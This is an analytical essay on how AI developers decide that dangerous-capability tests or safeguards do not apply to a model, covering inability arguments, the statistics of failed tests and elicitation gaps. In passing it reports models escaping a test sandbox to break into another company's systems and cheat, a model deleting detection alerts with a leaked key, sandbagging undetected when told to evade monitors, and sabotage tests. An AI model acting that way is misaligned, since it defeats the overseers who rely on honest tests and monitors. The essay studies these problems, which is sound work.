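# Scrutinizing AI developers' claims that a hazard or test does not apply to their model

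## What developers exclude, and on what grounds

AI companies test their most capable models for dangerous abilities before release and decide which of those tests to skip for a particular model. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna, the weakest of the three models in its GPT-6 family, without running its tests for the most severe level of biological danger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains this in only one sentence, which says that Luna had scored below an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every test for the level below.

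A developer makes an exclusion when it holds that a hazard, test or safeguard does not apply to its model. It may argue this at length, cover it in a sentence, or never mention it. Exclusions are common and often sensible. GPT-5.6 Sol fell short on all four of the severe tests, which makes the exclusion for Luna look reasonable at first. However, the tests Luna was given are mostly about spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures, while the ones it was not given are about predicting how proteins and viruses behave. Inferring that Luna would also fall short works only if a model that is worse than Sol at spotting those mistakes is also no better than Sol at making those predictions.

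### From a test result to a safeguard

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for instance by guiding someone through making a pathogen or by breaking into computer systems on its own. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Besides choosing a hard task, the tester therefore has to decide who the attacker is and what still stands in their way. The result can depend heavily on the choice of test. In one study that Musheno cites, non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025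 made no significant difference to whether people could complete the multi-stage work.

A company's safety framework sets out what it tests for and what it will do about the results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, compares twelve of these frameworks. Nine contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company has to add safeguards. All twelve include some safeguards for models on release.

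Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two capability thresholds. In biology, a model at the "High" threshold could give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. A model at "Critical" could help an expert create a new and highly dangerous one, or carry out the whole engineering process without people. Having someone build a weapon would be an unsafe test, so OpenAI runs automated proxy tests instead. For each test it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that would suggest the model may have reached the capability threshold. Staff compile the results into a report for an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, which can find that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for deeper study.

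OpenAI must have safeguards in place before release if the finding is High, and during development too if it is Critical. Safeguards include refusals, usage monitoring, access limits, and security for the model's weights (the trained numbers that a thief could copy and run). A second report covers how well the safeguards work. The committee then makes a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decides.

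Developers use a good deal of judgment in deciding which safeguards a test score calls for. Astra, the strongest of the GPT-6 models, passed the indicative mark on three of the four High-level biology tests. One of those three was a multiple-choice test of tacit laboratory knowledge with a mark of 80%. Astra's raw score was 63%, and it passed only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, which raised the score to 90%. OpenAI also suspects that two of the three tests have become too easy to be informative. It decided to treat Astra as High as a precaution, but said further laboratory studies might change its mind.

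Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began in 2023 with a similar scheme of if-then commitments, in which stricter safeguards would apply if a model exceeded a certain level of ability. In February, Anthropic (2026) called the pre-set levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still pairs thresholds with safeguards in a table, but Anthropic no longer tries to specify in advance which tests will be decisive. It recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety.

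When fully developed, such an argument is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review of the same twelve companies' frameworks, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) distinguish three possible grounds for a safety case: the model cannot do the harm (an inability argument), safeguards would prevent it, or the model is unlikely to attempt it. Most readers never see a full safety case, only the system card, which is the developer's public report on a model's tests and safeguards. Most exclusions appear in the system card.

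Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave them between 8% and 34%. Among other things, they criticize wording like "may consider" and "as appropriate" at the points where a company would have to do something burdensome. They scored written commitments, so a company may behave better or worse than its score suggests. The wording has begun to matter legally. California's law SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also relies on such frameworks. OpenAI (2026) now publishes a separate document that relates its practices to both sets of rules.

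### Six grounds

Exclusions that look alike on the page can rest on quite different grounds.

- The model lacks the ability. OpenAI ran four Critical-level biology tests on Astra, found it short of the mark on all four, and concluded that it need not treat the model as Critical.
- The model is too weak to be in scope. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that the company distils from one below High (trains to imitate it, usually at smaller size) ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in ability.
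- Another model's results cover it. When Anthropic judged in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 posed very low alignment risk, meaning risk from the model acting against its developer's intentions, it relied partly on its earlier assessment of Claude Fable 5, a model at least as capable overall.
- A condition for the safeguard is not met. Anthropic requires outside review of its risk reports only in certain circumstances, and in February 2026 it held that its models did not yet call for it.
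- No valid test exists. OpenAI keeps nuclear weapons off its list of tracked dangers, partly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting.
- The developer leaves the matter out without comment. METR's list of threats in the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, has biology and cyberattacks but not automated AI research, which is among the three threats that frameworks most often cover.

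The grounds for an exclusion matter because they determine what would overturn it. A better test can refute a claim that a model lacks a capability. If the claim is that a condition has not been met, the dispute may be about how to read a rule, which no experiment can settle, as in OpenAI's dispute with its critics over the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Developers may still test a model that is weaker than others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 states that the model "does not advance our capability frontier", but Anthropic still tested it in several risk areas.

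The lack of a valid test is the oddest ground for excluding a hazard, because it has no bearing on how dangerous the model is. OpenAI will track a hazard only if it is "measurable" and meets four other conditions, so a danger can stay off the list because the science of testing is immature. OpenAI does address nuclear risk by training its models to refuse high-risk questions about weapons and checking that they do, but checking this safeguard doesn't show what the model could do without it. Anthropic makes a comparable choice about automated research. Its threshold covers fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself, but for now its tests cover only AI. Anthropic's reasons are that AI research is easier to assess and that faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other dangers. The second reason is better because it is about risk.

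Some exclusions fit more than one category. OpenAI puts biological and chemical weapons under one heading and uses its biology tests as the indicator for both, on the ground that biological threats are potentially more severe. Severity is a good reason to test biology first, but not to assume that a model's biology scores track its skill in chemistry.

Unexplained omissions are the hardest to deal with because there is no stated reason to examine. A missing entry in METR's table might reflect a considered decision or an oversight. The table can also only show omissions of dangers that someone else has already thought of. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies score near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

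### Ruled out, untested, not ruled out, contained

Readers need to know the state of the evidence as well as the ground for an exclusion. A developer has ruled a danger out only if it has concluded from evidence that the model is below the threshold. It has not done so if it never investigated the danger, or if it investigated and the results were inconclusive.

| Position | What the developer has | What normally follows |
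|---|---|---|
| Ruled out | Results from this model that put it below the threshold | No safeguards for that threshold |
| Untested | A reason for not testing this model | No safeguards for that threshold |
| Not ruled out | Results that fit either answer | Safeguards as a precaution, and more testing |
| Contained | Results that put the model over the threshold, and evidence about the safeguards | Release with those safeguards |

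People confuse the first two rows because the outcome is the same in both. GPT-6 Sol, the middle model of the family, was given the Critical-level biology tests and fell short of that level, while Luna was not given them. OpenAI released both with the safeguards it had already built for the previous generation.

OpenAI took the other two positions on Astra's cyber abilities within a month. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. It tightened its security and paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet the new controls. By the release on September 3, it had decided that Astra was over the threshold. In one of its tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a browser and built a working attack in 29 hours, then adapted it to the official stable version in another 12. OpenAI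 released Astra anyway, arguing that its safeguards were sufficient. The case for safety now depends on refusals, monitors and access rules rather than on anything the model is unable to do, and evidence about those safeguards is a separate matter.

A model can also meet one threshold but not another. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. It made this judgment "with some uncertainty", and it kept biological safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1, the version for general release.

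A system card does not always make clear whether the developer has ruled a hazard out, has not tested for it, or has tested without settling the question. Suppose a company releases a model called Heron, and its system card contains the sentence "Heron does not reach our threshold for biological weapons." The company may have run its full set of biology tests on a version of Heron that does not refuse, given it good tools, and got scores far below the threshold, in which case it has ruled the danger out. It may instead have run no biology tests and reasoned that Heron does worse on general science questions than last year's model, which was below the threshold, in which case Heron is untested. Or the scores may have been close to the threshold, with the laboratory study still running, and the safety committee decided that nobody had shown that Heron crossed it. In that case the company has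 not ruled the danger out, and another company with the same scores might have written "we cannot rule it out" and switched on its safeguards.

The company could believe the sentence in each of these cases. To tell them apart, a reader needs to know which tests the company ran on Heron itself, in what configuration, and how close the scores came to the threshold. A sentence about risk would be even vaguer, because "Heron poses low risk" could also describe a very capable model with good safeguards.

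### Why no model gets every test

Some exclusions are unavoidable, because the most informative tests are also the slowest. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, describes a rough order of work. A developer can begin by comparing the new model with one it has already assessed. If that does not settle the question, it tests for skills whose absence holds attackers back, such as laboratory technique. If the model seems to supply all of those, the developer simulates a large part of the attack, for example by giving novices a safe version of the task with and without the model's help. The Forum considers such simulations too demanding to run on every model, and suggests periodic studies of the field as a whole. Anthropic has also found that laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

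Some tests are dangerous to run, so running them unnecessarily adds risk as well as expense. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information that helped them cheat on the test.

If an exclusion misses a real danger, the developer may release the model without the safeguards it needs. OpenAI's framework addresses events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may prefer to select too many models for further assessment, since missing a harmful capability is worse than running an extra test.

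That is easy to accept when it means running one more test, but the case is less clear when it means adding a safeguard that affects users every day. In a test with harmless biology questions, GPT-5.6 Sol refused about 1%, while GPT-6 Luna, which was safer on the severe questions, refused about 4%. The extra refusals may be justified if the danger is real, but if it is not, students and researchers lose answers with no gain in safety. In cybersecurity, the people losing help would include defenders. After the July break-in, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. Caution can also delay development, as it did in August when OpenAI paused work on Astra before it knew whether the model was over the threshold.

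Anthropic reports that it added biological safeguards although it could not show that the risk was high, and that the same uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to do the same.

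## The argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability

A developer that says it has ruled a danger out is relying on an inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes this as the argument that a system is "not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it attempts to". The argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on other safeguards working. If a model can't build a working cyberattack, it hardly matters whether a user gets around its refusals, whether the monitors miss him, or whether somebody steals the weights. Few developers write the argument out, but anyone who uses a capability test to show that a system is safe is making it implicitly, as the British government's AI Security Institute points out in its *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*.

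### The premises

Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. The developer knows the ways in which the model could cause the harm.
2. Each of those ways requires some ability, X.
3. A proxy test, T, is no harder than X, so a model with X could pass it.
4. The model failed T.
5. The test drew out the model's full ability.
6. Therefore the model lacks X and cannot cause the harm.

To rule out a danger, a developer needs a test that every dangerous model would pass, and that usually means a fairly easy one. Someone who can't swim a length of a pool can't swim the English Channel, so a pool test can rule out Channel swimmers. But a model that fails a hard test may still be dangerous, just as someone who gives up halfway across the Channel may still be able to swim out to a moored boat.

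*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out the argument for cyberattacks. It is a template for developers to fill in and contains no results from a real model. Its top-level claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Under that claim it lists "risk models", each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the AI cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of attacker.

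To show this, the developer gives the model capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system and retrieves a hidden string. One set covers finding vulnerabilities and another exploiting them. Ideally, the developer also has non-experts and apprentices attempt the exercises with only internet search to help, so that a score corresponds to a level of human skill. If the model scores below the apprentices in every relevant set-up, the claim holds for that attacker, method and target. Goemans and colleagues attach evidence to each step and list its defeaters, specific doubts that would undermine the step if true.

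The premise that the developer knows the ways to cause harm is hard to support with evidence. Governments keep some methods of attack secret, so a developer may need help from a national cybersecurity agency even to list the known ones. Nobody can write a test for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. The template deals with new attacks by having the developer watch for them after release, revise the safety case, and take the model offline in an emergency. The argument then rests on a promise about how the company will behave, rather than on the model's inability to cause harm. Goemans and colleagues name two defeaters: the harm could come faster than the monitoring, and companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. A developer also can't withdraw a model whose weights it has published.

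The premise that every route requires X can fail because the tasks that are hard for models differ from those that are hard for people. The template saves work by testing only the "easiest" risk models, because a system incapable of basic attacks is unlikely to manage advanced ones. This is sensible if tasks have roughly the same order of difficulty for every model and person. In OpenAI's simulated-network tests, however, GPT-5.2-Codex failed two scenarios that the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had solved, although OpenAI considered the newer model stronger at cyber work. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, suggest that a language model trained on genomic data might identify biological threats that people miss. Such a model could reach a harmful result without the step that stops human attackers.

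Whether the test is no harder than X depends partly on how the developer scores it. Practice systems are mostly easier to attack than real ones because they have fewer defenders and less clutter, so failing on them is stronger evidence that a model lacks the capability. But scoring rules can make a test harder. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex had to evade a network's detection system. It set off too many alerts, found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts, and retrieved the flag. OpenAI regarded the key as an oversight in the test and removed it, after which the model failed. Removing the key is reasonable if the purpose is to measure the intended skill, but real networks also have keys left in log files. Goemans and colleagues also warn that commercial pressure may lead testers to choose tasks that the model does badly on.

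Whether a model fails a test depends on where the developer set the pass mark and how many attempts it allowed. If the model scores near the mark, a few attempts can determine whether it passes.

The premise that tests show a model's full ability can fail because of weak elicitation or sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues would match the elicitation effort to the attacker, with modest effort for a novice and the best available methods for a state. Even the best methods may fall short, because a state could train the model on a private collection of vulnerabilities that the testers have never seen. They would therefore set the threshold conservatively, to allow for some ability that the tests miss.

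Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that such tests can never establish that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Success at a task proves that the model has the ability, but a model that fails might still succeed with further training or better tools, and no principled method exists for telling when testers have elicited everything the model can do. Tests therefore put only a lower bound on ability. OpenAI acknowledges this in its card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model might do.

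Taken strictly, this objection would defeat every inability argument, but Barnett and Thiergart allow for a weaker kind of claim about misuse. Attackers cannot misuse an ability they cannot extract from the model, so testers only have to be better than attackers at extracting it. Testers can have advantages, such as a version of the model without refusals or permission to train it further, but they lose these if the weights leak. This reasoning also does not cover a model that acts on its own, which might use abilities that its testers never found. The objection is therefore much stronger against a claim that a misaligned model could not do damage than against a claim that a chatbot could not make a novice dangerous.

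### Tests that can rule out but not rule in

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published with a new coding model in February 2026, is an unusually clear example of this argument. In cybersecurity, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it removes the bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI examined past incidents that had caused severe harm in either way and found that they had all required the same three skills. It paired each skill with a test.

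| Skill | Test | What counts as success | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting advanced vulnerabilities | Professional capture-the-flag | At least one success in 12 tries | Level with its successor | Level with its predecessor |
| Consistency | CVE-Bench: real flaws in web applications | Success on a single try, averaged over three runs | 87% | 90% |
| Carrying out a whole attack | Cyber Range: simulated networks | At least one success in 16 tries at a scenario | 53% | 80% |

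OpenAI calls excelling on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for the High rating. If it is necessary, a model that fails any one of them is not High. A model that passes all three may still fall short of High, because the tests leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. Capture-the-flag exercises follow scripted paths, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the simulated networks have no defenders who might notice the intruder and respond.

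In November 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved most of the simulated networks but fell short of the passing marks for capture-the-flag and CVE-Bench. OpenAI said that a model that makes even occasional mistakes cannot carry out attacks at scale, and its Safety Advisory Group recommended against a High rating. OpenAI then ruled out a High rating for GPT-5.2-Codex because it lacked consistency. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High. It switched on the safeguards but said it had no definitive evidence that the model had the capability. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, its test of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI reported this evidence against the capability but kept the precautionary rating.

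This is a better argument than most developers publish, because a reader can see which skills matter, why they matter, what result would change the conclusion, and where the argument is weak. OpenAI ran CVE-Bench on 34 challenges, three times each, for 102 attempts in total. The three-point gap between GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex is therefore about three attempts, and chance could easily produce it. OpenAI does not give the pass mark in the card. If it lay between the two scores, chance may have decided whether one of the models counted as consistent. The improvement on the simulated networks, from 8 of 15 scenarios to 12, is much harder to attribute to chance.

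An attacker may not need consistency at all. OpenAI requires it because failed attempts give defenders a chance to notice, which is true when someone is probing a live network. But someone searching for flaws in software he has downloaded can fail a thousand times in private and needs to succeed only once, so a low score on CVE-Bench does little to rule out that the model could help him. OpenAI inferred the three skills from past incidents, and the attackers in those incidents may have needed consistency partly because every attempt took skilled human labour.

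The same card contains a less careful inability argument. OpenAI says it can rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex reaches the High threshold for AI self-improvement, which it defines as the equivalent of a good mid-career research engineer. The evidence comes from two tests. In Monorepo-Bench, the model has to reproduce changes that people made to a large internal codebase, and in OpenAI-Proof Q&A, it has to diagnose 20 problems that each delayed a major project at OpenAI by at least a day. GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as its predecessor on the first test and slightly worse on the second. OpenAI states no pass mark for either test and doesn't explain why a model equal to a mid-career engineer would have to do well on them. The results show that the model is not much better than its predecessor, which supports OpenAI's conclusion only if the predecessor was safely below the threshold.

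By September OpenAI had replaced both tests. OpenAI explains in the Astra card that Monorepo-Bench was becoming too easy and that some of the OpenAI-Proof problems were unsolvable under the test conditions. Unsolvable problems are especially damaging in a test meant to rule out a capability, because even the most capable model would fail them. OpenAI does not say how many of the 20 problems were unsolvable. Its conclusion about GPT-5.3-Codex may well have been correct, but the evidence for it was weaker than it looked in February.

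Apollo Research, an outside company that tests models for deception, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex short machine-learning tasks and told it to sabotage them. The model scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2, and did better than human experts. Apollo noted that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rest mainly on a model's inability. The tasks took place in a sandbox and did not test whether the model could hide sabotage from people watching for it.

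### How much a failed test should count

Some simple mathematics shows how far a clean result can be trusted. Suppose that a model attempts a task n times and never succeeds. If its true chance of success on each try is p, and the tries are independent, the chance of seeing nothing but failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

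The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 60 failures in a row, p could still be as high as 5%.

An attacker with a 5% chance of success per try can keep trying. In 100 tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Sixty straight failures are therefore compatible with near-certain success for an attacker who makes 100 tries. To show with the same confidence that such an attacker has at most a 5% chance overall, the developer would have to lower the bound on each try to about 0.05%, which takes roughly 5,800 straight failures.

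The calculation assumes that the attacker's tries are like the tester's. The bound is too optimistic if the attacker learns from each failure and changes his approach, and too pessimistic if the model fails because it lacks some piece of knowledge, since the next hundred tries will then probably fail as well. Rare successes are more worrying in cybersecurity than in biology because an attacker can try more often. A program can check in seconds whether an exploit works, so an attacker can make thousands of attempts. Growing a virus takes time, materials and a laboratory, so an attacker may get only a few.

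The other important quantity is the test's sensitivity, the probability that it detects an ability the model really has. Suppose that, before the test, other evidence suggests a 30% chance that the model has the dangerous ability. Suppose also that the test gives no false alarms, so that a model without the ability always fails. If the sensitivity is s, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a model which failed has the ability anyway:

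0.3 × (1 − s) / (0.3 × (1 − s) + 0.7)

If the test's sensitivity is 0.8, the model's failure on it lowers the chance that the model has the ability from 30% to 8%. If the sensitivity is 0.4, perhaps because the testers gave the model poor tools, the chance falls only to 20%. Getting it below 1% would take a sensitivity of about 0.98. Developers seldom report a test's sensitivity, understandably, because measuring it directly would require a collection of models already known to have the ability.

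The starting probability that the model has the capability matters just as much. If the model fails a test with a sensitivity of 0.8, a starting probability of 5% falls to about 1%, while one of 60% falls only to 23%. This fits the AI Security Institute's advice that the inability argument is good for systems of low enough ability, but that confidence in it should fall as results approach the threshold. Near the threshold, people become less sure that the test measures the right thing, that the threshold is in the right place, and that the model is not holding back.

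Combining tests can also mislead. OpenAI's cyber rule clears a model that fails any one of three tests. Suppose each test catches 90% of High models and the tests miss independently. A High model would then pass all three only 73% of the time, so the combined rule would miss more High models than any single test would. If a model had a 30% chance of being High before testing, it would still have about a 10% chance after failing at least one of the three, compared with 4% after failing a single test used alone. Requiring a model to pass all three tests before rating it High reduces false alarms, but it is a worse way to rule out a danger unless each test is almost certain to catch a High model. Failing all three by a wide margin would be stronger evidence that a model isn't High, and reporting the actual scores would show whether that happened.

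Goemans and colleagues recognise that their template treats each claim as either true or false, and they suggest attaching probabilities. If each of the five premises is 90% likely to be true, and they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 59%. This is the probability that the argument has shown the model to be safe. The probability that the model is safe may be higher, because it could lack the capability even if a premise is false.

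### When published results do not support the conclusion

Readers cannot do any of this arithmetic if a developer does not explain how its results lead to its conclusion. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs websites that track AI companies' safety practices, criticized OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for this in 2025, arguing that their reports mostly did not support their claims that their models lacked dangerous capabilities, especially in biology and cybersecurity.

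OpenAI said that its model o3 could not yet help novices create known biological threats but was on the cusp of being able to. Of the four biology tests it reported, it described one as close to saturation, and o3 matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why a model with those scores was still below the threshold. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing the scores to human performance or saying what score would have changed its conclusion. In cybersecurity, OpenAI said that its models did not do well enough on professional capture-the-flag challenges, yet its Deep Research model had solved 70% of them without using the internet. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 scored "generally higher" than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, but the older model had already passed two of the three.

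Stein-Perlman accepted that Google DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to suggest that its models were not dangerous, but objected that the company had given no thresholds. He also argued that the companies were getting weaker performance from their models than real users would. In one of his examples, Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, but the score rose to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

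Experts who weigh many results can still say which ones mattered most and what would have changed their conclusion. A company therefore does not really answer the complaint by saying that it judges all the evidence together and that no single score is decisive, though this is a fair description of expert judgment. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group said in November 2025 that it had reviewed "the totality of the evidence", and Anthropic has since stopped naming decisive tests in advance. Stein-Perlman thought that explaining a conclusion in this way should be easy, whereas better elicitation would take the companies more effort.

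OpenAI has since partly provided it. Its three-part argument about GPT-5.3-Codex is the sort of explanation he wanted, and the Astra card gives numerical marks for the biology tests and describes where they came from. OpenAI's treatment of self-improvement has changed less.

### What developers still say their models cannot do

OpenAI cannot claim that Astra is below any cybersecurity threshold, because Astra has reached Critical, the highest in its framework. A developer that relied on the seven hardest challenges in Irregular's test of real software and hardware would have ruled Critical out. Astra solved none of them, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. But zero successes in seven tries is consistent with a success rate as high as about 35%. When OpenAI's own experts gave the model web access and up to 64 subagents, copies that work in parallel, it broke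 into a hardened browser and an operating system.

Anthropic also relies on safeguards for its newest model. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), cyber and biology safeguards allow the company to make Fable available to everyone. Vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, the same model with looser restrictions.

Anthropic still claims, with some doubt, that Mythos 5.1 lacks dangerous capabilities related to new biological weapons. OpenAI still makes the same claim about Astra, based on four tests of biological prediction.

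| Test | OpenAI's mark for Critical | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| How well altered shells of a gene-therapy virus package | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| How single mutations change a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as a bacterial virus and its host DNA evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Astra scored far below the mark on all but the first test. OpenAI tested a helpful-only version as well as the normal one on those three, so refusals do not explain the low scores. The marks themselves have weaker support. OpenAI set them after internal discussion and consultation with outside experts, and it admits that choosing a mark is difficult for three of the tests. Nobody has shown that a model able to help create a new pathogen would have to score 0.60 on predicting changes to a human protein.

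The tests also cover only part of what could make a model Critical. OpenAI lists several bottlenecks: creative ideas, novel design, laboratory help, operational help and automation. All four tests concern design. A model's failure on them rules out Critical only if every route to Critical requires the kind of prediction they test. An expert who can already do the design might get decisive help from the model with the laboratory work. OpenAI's definition of Critical also includes a model that carries out the whole engineering cycle without people.

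SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra with different tasks and found some signs of greater ability. Astra was the first model it had tested to produce designable proteins within SecureBio's limits on time and computing power. It was also the first to give an answer that got full marks on a test of evading DNA order screening, although SecureBio's experts doubted that the answer would work reliably in practice. These results make it harder to treat the four prediction tests as covering everything that matters in biological design, though they do not show that Astra is Critical.

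Google DeepMind has added "tracked capability levels" below its highest thresholds (Google DeepMind, 2025; announcement extended in April 2026). According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels trigger assessment and proportionate safeguards once a risk becomes significant, before the model reaches a critical level. Less therefore depends on whether the company is right that a model falls just below a critical level.

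The most contested claims are about AI research. OpenAI says that Astra does not reach its High threshold for self-improvement. In a debugging test, Astra fixed 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days. OpenAI says this score is below its cutoff but does not give the cutoff. It also says that Astra's good result at speeding up the training of a small language model does not show that it can run training at the largest scale. This limitation is a good reason not to conclude that Astra is High, but it is not evidence that Astra is below High, because results on a small model don't show whether Astra could train large ones.

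Anthropic's position on the risk from automated AI research changed within about two months. In September it assessed the risk as low because Mythos 5.1 remained well below the level of its human researchers and was speeding up the company's progress only in line with existing trends. It added that METR's external testing was consistent with this. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that in early November Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. To meet the threshold, overall progress must be, or be expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI doing the work.

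Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation of Anthropic, thinks the company has already crossed this line. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks most of the acceleration is probably due to AI. Because the range extends both below and above two, the estimate fits Cotra's view and Anthropic's more cautious wording about equally well. Outsiders cannot settle the matter from the published evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. Much of that evidence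 also had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's threshold measures the outcome directly rather than through a proxy test. This is an advantage because the tests that models still fail may be poor guides to acceleration. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report from November, find that the abilities of public models are also getting harder to measure. The clearest remaining weakness is in judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

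If Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled while models remain this weak at judgment, then models do not need good research judgment to produce the kind of acceleration the company's threshold describes. People can supply the judgment while the models write code and run experiments. A test of judgment would then be harder than the threshold requires, and a developer who cited those failures as evidence that AI cannot yet automate research would have ruled out full automation at most.

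Arguments that depend on safeguards can also include inability claims. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning works only if the model cannot hide what it is doing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its case that misalignment risk is low with the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", but lists as a limitation that these may be stronger than the company believes. OpenAI makes a similar claim about Astra, with more evidence against it. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that OpenAI has seen no sign of Astra concealing its reasoning within ordinary text, and infers that evasion may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. However, when OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without being caught.

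## Tests that understate what a model can do

A model can fail a test it is able to pass, without deliberately underperforming, because the testers gave it poor tools or stopped it too soon. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test shows and what a determined user could get from the model. Testers can never be sure they have found everything a model can do, so researchers improve one part of a test at a time and see how far the score rises. Sometimes the score hardly changes, but it can rise enough to overturn a developer's claim that a hazard or test does not apply.

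### What holds scores down

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, shows the model its task and carries out the model's commands. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that ARC Prize, which tests how well models cope with unfamiliar game-like environments, scored GPT-6 Astra at 63% with one harness and 99% with another. noze concludes that such a score measures the complete system rather than the model. An attacker also uses a complete system, and may build a better one than the testers did. The result shows that a single engineering choice can change a score by 36 points, but the games have nothing to do with weapons, so it gives no reason to expect the same gap on a biology test.

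The number of tries and the amount of computing time are easier to study, because testers can vary them in small steps. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks. They let each model submit up to 999 answers to a problem and gave it far more tokens than usual. Tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes, and testers use them to measure computing effort.

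| Benchmark | Gain from resubmitting answers | Usual and enlarged token budgets | Gain from the enlarged budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 17.3 points | 64,000 and 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 6.4 points | 1 million and 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 10.4 points | 7.3 million and 10 million | 1.3 points |
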